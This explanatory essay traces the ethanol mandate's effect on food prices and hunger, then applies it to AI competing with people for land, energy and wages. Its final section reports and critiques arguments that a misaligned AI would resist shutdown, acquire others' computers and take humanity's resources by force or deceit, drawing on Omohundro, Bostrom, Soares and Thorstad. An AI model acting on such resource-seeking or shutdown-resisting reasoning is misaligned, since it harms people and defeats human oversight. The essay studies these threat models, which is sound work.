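Ethanol is an alcohol that most cars can burn if it makes up no more than about a tenth of their fuel. American producers make it mainly from maize. In 2005 Congress required fuel companies to use 7.5 billion gallons a year by 2012. In 2007 it raised the target to 36 billion gallons of biofuel by 2022, of which maize ethanol could supply 15 billion.

Refiners and fuel blenders have to meet their quota even when maize is expensive. The government can waive part of it, but in 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency refused a request from Texas to halve it.

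Ethanol had other support too. Donald Mitchell, then an economist at the World Bank, lists a tax credit of 51 cents for each gallon blended and a tariff of 54 cents on each gallon imported (*A Note on Rising Food Prices*, 2008). The tariff limited ethanol imports from Brazil, where growers had expanded sugar cane fast enough to supply both fuel and food. High oil prices also made ethanol attractive, so fuel companies would have bought some even without any law.

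In the 2007/08 season, US ethanol producers used about 81 million tonnes of maize, a quarter of the national crop, and the share was growing. Roberts and Schlenker (2010), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, calculate that the 2009 requirement of roughly 11 billion gallons would take 4.23 billion bushels, about a third of the 2007 crop. That maize contains around 5 percent of the calories the world grows as maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. The ethanol supplied about 8 percent of American gasoline consumption.

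### Why taking 5 percent of the crop raises prices by much more

The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the same measure for the amount farmers produce. *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (Berry, Roberts and Schlenker, 2012) estimates a demand elasticity of −0.05 and a supply elasticity of 0.11 for the four staple crops combined. At these values, if prices rise by 10 percent, people and livestock consume only 0.5 percent less, and farmers grow only 1.1 percent more.

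Suppose fuel companies take 5 percent of the calories. The price has to rise until lower consumption and extra production together make up for them. Each 1 percent increase in price makes up 0.16 percent, so:

price increase = 5 ÷ (0.11 + 0.05) ≈ 31 percent

At that price, farmers grow about 3.4 percent more and everyone else consumes about 1.6 percent less. However, ethanol plants sell their leftover grain as animal feed. If that returns a third of the calories, the net loss is 3.3 percent and the price rises by about 21 percent.

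If farmers could not grow any more, lower consumption would have to make up the whole 5 percent, and the price would roughly double. This is nearly the case between harvests, when only stored grain can add to supply, so prices jump most when stocks are low.

Elasticities are hard to measure because prices and harvests affect each other. In 2004, for example, fear of a fungus led some American farmers to plant fewer soybeans, which pushed up the expected price. Simply comparing prices with planting would give the false impression that high prices make farmers plant less.

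Roberts and Schlenker got around this problem by using unusually good and bad yields, which mostly reflect the weather. A bad harvest raises prices for reasons unrelated to demand, so the fall in consumption shows how buyers respond to higher prices. The bad harvest also reduces stocks, which raises the price farmers expect the next year, and the amount they then grow shows how producers respond.

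*Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker 2013), the published version of the study, estimates that the US mandate raised staple prices by 20 percent if a third of the crop is recovered as feed (95 percent confidence interval: 14 to 35 percent). The method treats four crops as one and leaves out transport costs and trade barriers, so the result is a world average that could differ greatly from the effect in a particular country.

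In the 2010 version, almost all the extra production comes from farming about 30 million more acres worldwide rather than from higher yields. Clearing that land could cancel out ethanol's climate benefit.

### Estimates from 3 to 75 percent

Estimates of how much biofuels contributed to the crisis vary widely. The table includes several that Mitchell reviewed. It also draws on Elliott's slides comparing estimates, *Biofuels and Food Prices*, and on a later model by Roberts and Tran (2012).

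| Source of estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bush administration | Share of the rise in world food prices | 3% |
| Roberts and Tran | Share of the rise in food prices, 2005–2011 (US mandate only) | 11–30% |
| International Food Policy Research Institute | Share of the rise in grain prices | 30% |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Share of the rise in maize prices | 70% |
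| Mitchell | Share of the rise in food prices, 2002–2008, including indirect effects | 70–75% |

A share of the price rise is different from a percentage increase in prices, and even specialists report these figures inconsistently. Elliott gives the food policy institute's result as 30 percent *of* the increase in grain prices, while Mitchell gives it as an increase *of* 30 percent. If grain prices had risen by 150 percent, the first would mean 45 percentage points and the second 30. Elliott and Mitchell also describe the Bush administration's 3 percent differently.

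The 20 percent price increase in Roberts and Schlenker's published study is only a small part of the price spike. Maize went from about $2 a bushel to almost $8 between 2006 and 2008, and an increase of 20 to 30 percent on $2 is only 40 to 60 cents. Roberts and Schlenker conclude that other causes probably mattered more, such as growing demand in Asia, drought in Australia and a weak dollar.

Mitchell reached his much higher figure by subtraction. The IMF's food price index rose 130 percent between January 2002 and June 2008. He attributes 35 to 40 percentage points of this to the weak dollar and the cost of energy, fertilizer and transport, and most of the rest to biofuels and their consequences. He counts low grain stocks, speculation and export bans among those consequences. He calls the method "ad hoc". Its main weakness is that any cause he missed or underestimated adds to the share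 he gives biofuels.

Mitchell does have evidence for some of the indirect effects. European subsidies for biodiesel encouraged farmers to grow rapeseed and sunflowers on land that could have grown wheat. In the largest wheat-exporting countries, the land added for these crops between 2001 and 2007 could have produced 26 million tonnes of wheat in 2007. He calculates that if farmers had grown wheat on that land throughout the period, world wheat stocks would have been almost as large in 2007 as in 2001, instead of falling by nearly half.

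Mitchell's argument about rice is more debatable. Nobody makes biofuel from rice, yet its price almost tripled between January and April 2008, with little change in production or stocks. He attributes the rise to bans on rice exports by governments alarmed by expensive wheat. Biofuels may have helped start that panic, but the governments could have responded differently.

The larger and smaller estimates are partly compatible because they measure different things. Roberts and Schlenker estimated the lasting effect of US ethanol alone, after farmers had time to respond, while Mitchell included European biodiesel and a panic when stocks were low. Roberts and Tran find that the mandate may have raised prices more in the initial spike than in the long run. The 3 percent figure is probably too low, since according to Mitchell it covers only maize prices. His own 70 to 75 percent is best read as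 an upper limit.

### Hunger and riots

Poor households in developing countries spend about half their income on food. If their food costs rise by 20 percent, they need 10 percent more income to eat as before. A household that spends a tenth of its income on food needs only 2 percent more. Farmers with grain to sell gain from higher prices, but most developing countries import more food than they export.

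The effect on hunger is harder to measure. Roberts and Schlenker estimate that if prices rose 30 percent, the world would consume 1.5 percent less of the four staples. The calories lost could feed about 106 million people at 2,000 calories per person a day. Fewer people than that would go hungry, because much of the maize and soybean crop feeds animals, so some of the reduction would be in meat.

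The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization originally estimated that the number of undernourished people passed 1 billion in 2009. In 2012 it revised its methods and concluded that hunger had increased much less than it had thought, partly because many governments had protected their people from world prices. The agency bases its measure on average food supplies over a year or more, so it can miss families who skipped meals for a few months or sold their animals to buy food.

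In Haiti, the senate dismissed the prime minister in April 2008 after days of violent protest over the cost of food. The timing of these and other riots suggests that prices were a cause, but neither Mitchell nor Roberts and Schlenker compared countries with and without riots. Roberts and Schlenker do cite research linking falls in income to civil conflict, and expensive food makes countries that import it poorer.

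Many poor countries had no food riots, probably in part because world prices did not fully reach their markets. India banned rice exports in October 2007, and Vietnam, Pakistan and others also restricted grain exports. These measures kept food at home but raised prices for countries that had to import it. Other governments cut tariffs on imported food. People who mainly ate cassava or millet from their own fields would have depended less on the price of wheat.

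Politics probably mattered too. A crowd can gather more easily in a capital city than in scattered villages, and fear of the police can keep hungry people at home. A country without riots may therefore still have had severe hunger. Homer-Dixon (1994) similarly argues in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* that people who leave their land because of scarcity are more likely to suffer "silent misery and death" than to fight if they lack a government's support.

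### Does scarcity cause war?

A project on scarcity and violence, led by the political scientist Homer-Dixon, found little evidence that shortages of farmland, water, forests or fish cause wars between countries. Governments had fought more often over oil and minerals, and he thinks this is because these resources can quickly strengthen an army. The same reasoning would help explain why governments compete harder over AI processors than over computer memory.

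He found much more evidence of violence inside countries. Plans for new dams along the Senegal River in West Africa made farmland more valuable, and partly for that reason Mauritania's ruling elite changed the law to take riverside land from black farmers. In 1989, killings in the valley set off ethnic violence that left several hundred people dead, and the government expelled about 70,000 black Mauritanians.

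Homer-Dixon deliberately chose cases that seemed to link scarcity with conflict. These cases can show that scarcity sometimes contributes to violence, but not how often. *Beyond Environmental Scarcity* (Hauge and Ellingsen, 1998) criticized most research in the field for lacking variation, for example by leaving out peaceful places, and for failing to control for other causes.

Later statistical work mostly weakened the case that scarcity causes armed conflict. In *Blood and Soil?*, Theisen (2008) tried to reproduce earlier results linking civil war to scarce land, water and forests, but could not reproduce several of them. Severe land degradation was the only kind of scarcity that clearly raised the risk of civil conflict. Poverty and dysfunctional institutions were better predictors. *Do Natural Resources Matter for Interstate and Intrastate Armed Conflict?*, a review by Koubi, Spilker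 and colleagues (2014), called the support for the scarcity argument "rather weak".

The question is still open. In *Natural resources and conflict*, Dasgupta, De Cian and Carraro (2020) combined results from many studies, with more than 900 estimates in an earlier version of the paper. They found that both scarcity and abundance of resources were associated with a higher probability of conflict, but the results depended heavily on the type of resource and on how researchers measured conflict.

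Water is the best documented case. *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, an Oregon State University study by Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, covers 1,831 events between countries that shared a river basin, from 1948 to 1999. It rates each event from −7, a declaration of war over water, to +7, a voluntary union of countries. Of these events, 1,228 were cooperative and 507 involved conflict. None was a declared war, though 21 were major military acts.

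The amount of water available per person did not predict conflict. Rapid change seemed to matter more, especially where countries lacked institutions to manage it. In basins with many dams, relations between countries with a water treaty averaged 4.2 on the scale, compared with 2.5 for those without one.

These figures can make relations look better than they are. In *Reflections on transboundary water conflict and cooperation trends*, Turgul, McCracken and colleagues (2024) agree that no modern war between countries has been over water, but warn that a treaty can preserve an unfair division of water imposed by the stronger side. In *Tracking Conflict and Cooperation Over the World's International Freshwater Resources*, Caplan, McCracken and colleagues (2023) report that 77 percent of a larger set of about 6,400 interactions up to 2008 were cooperative, though conflict had increased slightly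 since 2000.

The Oregon State records also leave out disputes within a single country. The Pacific Institute's *2023 Was a Record Year for Violence Over Water Resources* (2024) counts water-related violence more broadly and reports 347 incidents in 2023, up from 22 in 2000. Better news coverage probably explains some of that increase.

Sudden losses may be more dangerous than lasting scarcity. Vanden Eynde and Vargas, in *Climate change, natural resources, and conflict*, call the link between extreme weather and conflict one of the field's most robust findings. People can adapt to a dry climate over generations, but they have little time to adapt to a drought or a sudden jump in food prices. This would help explain how the 2008 price spike could cause riots even though scarcity in general is a poor predictor of war.

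### What applies to AI

Households can't easily cut back on electricity or drinking water, just as they can't easily eat less. A small shortfall can therefore raise the price a lot, and poor households can least afford the increase. On PJM's grid, the rules of the capacity auction make the price even more sensitive to shortages.

The ethanol mandate required fuel companies to buy a set amount of biofuel. No law requires AI companies to buy a set amount of power, but data centers keep buying electricity when it gets expensive because their equipment costs so much. A guaranteed supply can have a similar effect. Suppose a town promises a data center 40 of its 100 units of water, and a drought cuts the total to 80. If the town keeps its promise, everyone else's share falls by a third, from 60 units to 40.

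Governments could have relieved some of the pressure on food by suspending the ethanol mandate, without waiting for another harvest. Interruptible contracts with data centers would similarly protect supplies of power and water.

The biggest difference between ethanol plants and data centers is that data centers do not consume crops. A third of the US maize crop takes up roughly 26 million acres, over 30 times a generous estimate of the land under all US data centers. Unless AI companies start bidding for farmland on a far larger scale, they will affect food mainly through the cost of energy and fertilizer.

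Grain is also traded over much longer distances than electricity, so American demand for ethanol could raise the price of food in Haiti, whereas a data center in Virginia can raise electricity bills only on connected grids. But the supply of grain can grow faster, because farmers can plant more the following spring and new power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Grain prices fell sharply from the fall of 2008, partly because of the global recession. PJM's capacity price is still at its cap.

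## Could people be outbid for land and energy?

Ethanol helped raise grain prices in 2007 and 2008, and the higher prices hurt people who could still earn a wage. An AI that could do every job might push wages down and drive up the price of land and energy until some people could no longer afford food.

### Barnett's forecast

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. A subsistence wage is the lowest on which a person can stay alive. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work. The odds are his personal guesses, and they already allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people.

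The forecast is about wages, not welfare. A retired person may earn nothing and still live well on a pension. Barnett thinks people could live on investments, government payments and charity, and he is broadly optimistic about their welfare. But he warns that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and would then have no adequate wage to fall back on.

In the short run, he argues, AI workers could multiply faster than the factories and roads they need to be productive. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US rail network would be a huge undertaking. Extra workers add little when there aren't enough tools for them, so wages fall. But AI could also speed up construction and invention, and he thinks wages could keep rising for many years.

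He is more pessimistic about the long run because he expects invention to slow down. Even 1 percent annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would hold wages down.

In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and those who remained became more valuable. If AI can replace workers, this limit no longer holds, and wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI that does the same job.

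### A thousand times the workers on the same land

Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Y is output, L is labor (human and AI), K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land, which stays fixed. A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labor, capital and land together would double output. In a competitive market, each exponent is the share of income that goes to that input. The wage is therefore aY/L, and the rent on a unit of land is cY/W.

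Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and labor and capital both grow 1,000-fold. Output then grows by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 501. The table starts from an invented wage and land rent and ignores inflation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 501 |
| Yearly wage | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Yearly rent on an acre | $200 | $100,000 |
| Acres a yearly wage can rent | 300 | 0.3 |

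If it takes an acre to feed one person, a worker now needs $100,000 a year for the land alone but earns $30,000. The worker cannot afford to eat, even though the wage has only halved and the economy is 500 times larger.

Dividing the wage by the rent gives (a/c)(W/L). The technology term A cancels, so general technical progress cannot make land more affordable to someone living on a wage. If everything became ten times as productive, the wage would rise to $300,000 and the rent on an acre to $1 million, so a year's wage would still rent 0.3 acres.

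Growing food on less land does help people afford it. If a tenth of an acre could feed a person, the land would cost $10,000 a year, which a worker earning $30,000 could pay. Farmers have already been using less land. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Andy Masley, who says that American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024 and grew more food than ever on the rest. Indoor farms could save even more land, but they need a lot of electricity, which AI also uses.

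### Comparative advantage

A common reply to forecasts like Barnett's is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. This means there will always be some task that people give up less by doing than AI would, even if AI does it better.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, republished with clarifications in 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith imagines a fixed amount of computing power that can do either $2,000 worth of engineering or $1,000 worth of medicine in an hour. A human doctor can provide $200 worth of care in that hour and has no better use for the time. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the human sees the patient, even though the AI's care would be worth five times as much.

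The doctor's pay depends on computing power staying scarce. Suppose companies can add unlimited computing power for $50 an hour. They will keep adding it until another hour of engineering is worth only $50, and an hour with an AI doctor will cost $50 too. The human doctor provides a fifth as much care in an hour, so patients will pay her about $10. That is too little to live on, even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

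*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result with a formal model. In the model, as computing power expands, wages approach the value of the computing power that could do the same work.

If energy were the only thing limiting computing power, the doctor's pay could fall too low to buy food. Suppose the AI uses one kilowatt-hour of electricity an hour. An hour of the doctor's work then saves 0.2 kilowatt-hours, so in an eight-hour day she earns the price of 1.6 kilowatt-hours. A day's food contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours, not counting the energy needed to grow it. A change in the price of energy would not help her, because her pay and the cost of her food would rise or fall together.

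Smith recognizes this problem. He argues that comparative advantage protects human jobs if something limits AI without limiting people. A shortage of computing power would do that, but a shortage of energy would not, since people need energy too. In 2024 he thought chips might stay scarce even without government action, partly because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. In 2026 he stressed that he also favors legal limits on the energy and land that data centers can use.

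In May 2026, the economics website Econlib published a more optimistic version of the argument, in which computing power stays scarce partly because transistors can shrink only about 140-fold more before they reach the width of a carbon atom. But shrinking them 140-fold in both length and width would fit nearly 20,000 times as many in the same area, and companies can also make more chips.

Barnett replies that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but not a wage that buys enough food. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) adds that the theory is consistent with people keeping a few remaining tasks at a fraction of today's wages. A commenter on Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that if AI can replace people and needs fewer resources, the most productive use of the resources that keep people alive is to run more AI.

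### Overlap without a hostile AI

Input overlap matters in this argument because AI and people bid for the same land and energy. People could be outbid if an AI's owners find that an acre or a kilowatt-hour earns more when a machine uses it, even if no AI wants anything from people or intends them harm.

Markets have moved necessities to richer buyers before. Smith points out that farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. Growing crops for export may also have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s. Smith doubts that governments would let AI starve people, and expects them to tax its owners or restrict its use of energy.

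If AI ran on resources that people didn't need, wages could still collapse, since AI would compete for people's jobs. But AI would not drive up the price of food, so a small income from savings or benefits would buy much more than it would if AI and people needed the same resources.

### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whose labor became worth less than their keep. American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. The country had almost 26 million in 1920 but fewer than 3.4 million by 1958.

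Olmstead and Rhode estimate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the cropland feeding these animals peaked in 1915 at about 93 million acres, or roughly three and a half acres per animal. Between 1880 and 1920, work animals on farms ate the output of about 22 percent of harvested cropland, and those in cities and mines ate another 5 percent.

Engines run on fuel, so they did not take the horses' feed. Smith notes that food became cheaper, and that city land for stables and the human time needed to care for the animals were more important costs. When engines could do the work for less, owners had little reason to keep horses and could use the land for other things. Horses did badly even without competition for food, because they owned nothing and had no say in what happened to them.

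Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why people should do better:

- Engines beat horses by a similar margin at nearly every task, while AI's lead over people will vary from task to task.
- People can use new technology to become more productive, but a horse can't drive a tractor.
- People own the AI and will spend some of the profits on goods and services that other people provide.

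The last of these protects owners more than it protects everyone else. A person with no savings depends on the owners wanting something people can sell. Unlike a horse, though, that person may be able to vote for higher taxes on the owners.

### Are people and AI perfect substitutes?

Barnett's calculation treats AI as extra labor, which makes it a perfect substitute for human workers. Tabarrok points out that this is a stronger assumption than AI being better at everything. Under perfect substitution, an AI that can replace ten programmers must also be able to replace exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even people with and without a college education are not perfect substitutes for each other.

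The economist Philip Trammell shows how much this matters in a post about full automation, which compares several simple economies where machines can produce everything without people. The table applies three of his formulas to an economy that has one unit of labor and whose capital, including robots, grows from 1 unit to 100.

| Output | Assumptions | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|
| (√K + √L)² | Imperfect substitutes, nothing fixed | Rises 5.5-fold |
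| K + L | Perfect substitutes, nothing fixed | None |
| √(K + L) | Perfect substitutes, some resource fixed | Falls 86% |

Robots alone therefore don't guarantee lower wages. Wages fall in the last case because robots and people have to share the same limited resources. If people and robots are imperfect substitutes and some resource is fixed, wages could rise or fall.

Trammell also describes how wages could fall without any shortage of land. If robots become productive enough on their own, businesses may stop buying the equipment that human workers need. If a tailor's employer replaces the sewing machines with robots that make the whole garment, the tailor can produce much less.

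AI and people will probably never be perfect substitutes, since some customers will always prefer a human nurse or musician. That preference may support high wages for some people, but not for billions. Wages could still fall for people whose skills AI can copy closely.

### How long could growth outrun scarcity?

Land may hold back growth less than the example suggests. Trammell notes that only a small share of today's income pays for natural resources, and Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate of under 5 percent. If c were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the 1,000-fold expansion would cut wages by about 29 percent instead of half. But the formula keeps land's share of income constant however scarce land becomes, and wages would fall faster if that share grew.

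Technical progress could also keep wages rising in terms of most goods, though they would still buy less land every year. If labor and capital doubled every year, technology would have to improve by about 7 percent a year to keep wages steady in the original example. That is much faster than usual, but AI would be doing research too.

The faster the economy grows, the less time farmers would have to learn to grow food on less land. If labor and capital grew 3 percent a year, a 1,000-fold increase would take more than 230 years. At 30 percent a year it would take 26 years, and if they doubled every year it would take ten.

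The amount of land on Earth is nearly fixed, but AI and people don't need the same kind. Solar panels and servers can go in deserts, where few crops grow. Sunlight also brings Earth thousands of times as much energy as people use. The formula treats all land as interchangeable, so it overstates the pressure on farmland as long as AI can expand elsewhere. Barnett is thinking of a much later stage, when AI might use land throughout the solar system and turn its material into computers.

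### Who owns the land?

Landowners gain from the same high rents that hurt tenants. In the worked example, a worker who owned an average share of the land, 50 acres, would start with $60,000 in wages and $10,000 in rent. After the expansion, they would receive $30,000 in wages and about $5 million in rent. A worker who owned no land would have only the wages and could not afford food.

Many people own very little. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and that 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Those homes may not gain much value from automation, because most of their value comes from the building or from being near other people rather than from the amount of land. The price of a median US house would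 buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Barnett has since made a more detailed case for optimism with Besiroglu and Erdil in *Life after work* (2025). They still expect wages to collapse but think most people will be far better off. They calculate that if full automation raised US output and tax revenue tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They compare this future with Qatar, where foreigners make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month.

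Barnett and colleagues published the essay through Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have a commercial interest in reassuring people. Their example of Qatar shows who might be left out, because most of the country's welfare benefits go only to its citizens. They acknowledge that people with almost no capital might starve, though they consider this risk quite small in rich democracies.

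People in poor countries could face a larger risk. Trammell and Patel explain that these countries have been catching up with rich ones by giving underused workers better equipment. If robots could replace those workers, poor countries would lose that way to grow, and their governments might have little AI income to tax.

### Taxes and shares that keep pace with rents

A fixed payment would rent less land as rents rose. In the example, $50,000 a year would rent half an acre after the expansion, and only a quarter of an acre if rents doubled again. A payment funded by a tax on land rents would rise in proportion to them. If the government took 10 percent of all rents and divided the money equally, each person in the example would get about $500,000 a year, enough to rent five acres.

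Growiec and colleagues see other advantages in taxing land, since owners can't move it abroad and a tax doesn't reduce the supply. Energy is also easy to tax because meters already record how much electricity people use. But land taxes require assessors to separate the value of land from that of the buildings on it, and natural resources may remain too small a share of income to pay for everything.

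Growiec and colleagues favor policies that share the income from machines. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone rights to part of the income from companies' capital. The payments would grow with the economy. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these rights, because ownership could then become concentrated again. They expect a tax on the use of AI software to work less well in the long run, because most income would go to the owners of chips and robots.

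All of these policies need governments that can still collect taxes and enforce property rights, so they would not protect people from an AI that could ignore both.

### Reserving land and energy for people

Governments could also reserve some resources for people. In Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (2026), Smith suggests either sharing AI's income or setting aside enough natural resources for human use. He supports limiting data centers in the long run but opposes stopping their construction now, because he thinks this construction is the main source of US economic growth.

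A limit on AI's energy use could raise wages as well as protect household supplies. In the medical example, a limit that kept computing power scarce would let the doctor earn up to $200 an hour instead of $10. But people would go without the engineering and medical care that more AI could have provided.

Reserving land for people would not guarantee that poor people could afford it. A rich owner of AI companies could buy thousands of acres for a private estate, which would count as human use. Poor households would still need an income that kept up with rents, or a right to a minimum amount of land or food.

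A country that limited AI on its own might also fall behind its rivals. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) therefore recommends an international plan in which the United States and China help delay, until 2040, AI that is far more capable than people. Participating countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones and cap the production of robots and computing power. Companies would buy and trade permits for this production, and Growiec and colleagues note that the public would receive the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

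*Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the proposal, reports that it would cap the United States at 80 million robots in 2032, with permits costing around $200,000 each. At that price, permits for all 80 million would cost companies $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. The limits are looser than they sound, since production could still quadruple every year, a 1,000-fold increase in five years. According to the commentary, this would probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

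## Would a misaligned AI take what people need?

If it were capable enough, a misaligned AI, one with goals nobody intended, might ignore taxes and land reserves and take land and energy by force or deceit. No AI has yet seized the resources people live on, so the reasons to expect this come from theory. Much of that theory is about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people in nearly every field.

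### Why almost any goal calls for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because some means are useful for almost any goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, he gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, even ones that belong to someone else, because they would help it win. Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources that help with nearly everything.

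Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most agents would find some of the same means useful even if their final goals differed, such as acquiring resources, staying in existence, keeping the same goals and developing better technology.

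Even a modest goal may have no natural stopping point. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it had made 32, and then check again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would keep going if it had no better use for the resources.

Bostrom also gives conditions under which the argument weakens. An agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find that getting more of them isn't worth the effort. The same may be true of an agent whose equally powerful rivals have already claimed everything within reach.

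Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the argument to people in the blog post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to humanity. The AI could do more of whatever it was doing by using the energy and useful matter in plants, animals and people. It might also collect the sun's energy and so block the sunlight that keeps Earth warm. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might be a serious rival.

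### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) express the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step, an AI divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its actions can use up resources or produce more. The AI scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores and chooses the plan with the highest total.

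The proofs rely on a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns everything the AI puts into a region plus something extra. An example is building solar panels that generate more energy than it takes to make them. If the AI is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would provide resources that raise its score elsewhere, then every best plan involves taking resources from that region.

They illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of 0s and 1s. The AI can burn any digit, turning it into a useless X, to gain one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. In the example below, it gets a point for each 1 in its favored region, and nothing in the region where people live affects its score.

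| | Region the AI values | Region where people live | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 0 |
| Best result without touching people's region | 1 1 X X | 1 0 1 1 | 2 |
| Best result overall | 1 1 1 1 | X X X X | 4 |

A little concern for people might not change the outcome. If the AI lost one point for disturbing their region, it would still score 3 by burning everything there and only 2 by leaving it alone. If it lost three points, it would do better to leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that the AI takes resources from a region whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by changing that region.

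The model also predicts that an indifferent AI would trade with people only as long as it gained more from trade than from force. Trade could last a long time if the AI were not much stronger than humanity as a whole.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model is simple. It assumes an AI that knows how its actions will turn out and always finds the best plan. It also treats the AI as separate from its surroundings, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. It can handle rival AIs only if it assumes the AI can predict what they will do.

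### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that power-seeking theorems fall well short of predicting a catastrophe. Power can help with many goals, but a capable agent may not pursue it, and one that does may not try to take over the world. For example, Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

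He accepts that an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly, but finds this unsurprising, since he grinds coffee beans without caring about their welfare. The assumption that the AI would care so little needs an argument. In the Bit Universe, the designers have to choose how much each region counts. If they gave the human region a high weight, the AI would bring resources into it from elsewhere.

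Thorstad also describes a "wise fool" problem. The AI in these arguments is clever enough to defeat humanity, but its values are too crude for it to see why it shouldn't. He suggests possible fixes, such as having the AI estimate how likely people are to judge an action morally catastrophic and rule out actions that seem too risky.

Some of these fixes are harder than they sound. A high weight on the human region would not be enough by itself, because the Bit Universe AI would fill the region with 1s whether or not the people there wanted them. Also, a modern AI's values develop during training rather than being written in by developers as a list of weights, and training can go wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

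In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) agrees that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but says nobody has shown they will be misaligned enough to overthrow humanity. Many of the known failures involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

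The test shows that the model could recognize the right answer. It is weaker evidence of how a far more capable system would act when it had real power and much to gain.

The 2026 paper also criticizes a well-known theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, the theorem shows that for most possible sets of values, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Suppose an AI can reach three outcomes if it stays on and only one, being off, if it shuts down. If someone shuffled the values of the four outcomes at random, then three times out of four the best outcome would require staying on.

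Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states in which the AI does things like count sheep. If Dreamland had 100 states, it would contain the best outcome in 100 of 103 random shuffles. By the same reasoning, most AIs would choose to go there and stay. Either the danger is easy to fix, or counting options is a poor way to predict what an AI will do. Thorstad points out that random shuffling is also a poor description of how developers train AI.

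In a related analysis, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to test instrumental convergence. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to keep their options open, preserve their desires and leave less to chance. This list is much shorter than Bostrom's and doesn't include taking everyone else's resources.

Thorstad's objections are strongest against the claim that the theorems show AI takeover is likely. They are weaker against the narrower conclusion that an indifferent and overwhelmingly powerful AI would take what it could use. The probability of a takeover depends mainly on whether developers build such an AI, and we can't infer that from any of the theorems.

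### Twenty-one doublings

The electricity that the world's data centers used in 2025 works out at an average of about 55 gigawatts. Earth absorbs about 122 million gigawatts of sunlight, after clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect some of it back into space. The number of doublings that separate the two is:

log₂(122,000,000 ÷ 55) ≈ 21

Starting from 50 gigawatts also gives about 21 doublings, and an estimate wrong by a factor of two would change the answer by only one. The first would be the doubling that the IEA expects by about 2030.

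How long the rest would take depends on the growth rate. At the 2025 rate of 17 percent a year, 21 doublings would take about 93 years. AI-focused data centers start from a lower base, around 16 gigawatts, but at their 2025 growth rate of 50 percent they would need only about 39 years. The AI Futures Project's plan would allow robot production to quadruple every year. If power use grew that fast, 21 doublings would take less than 11 years.

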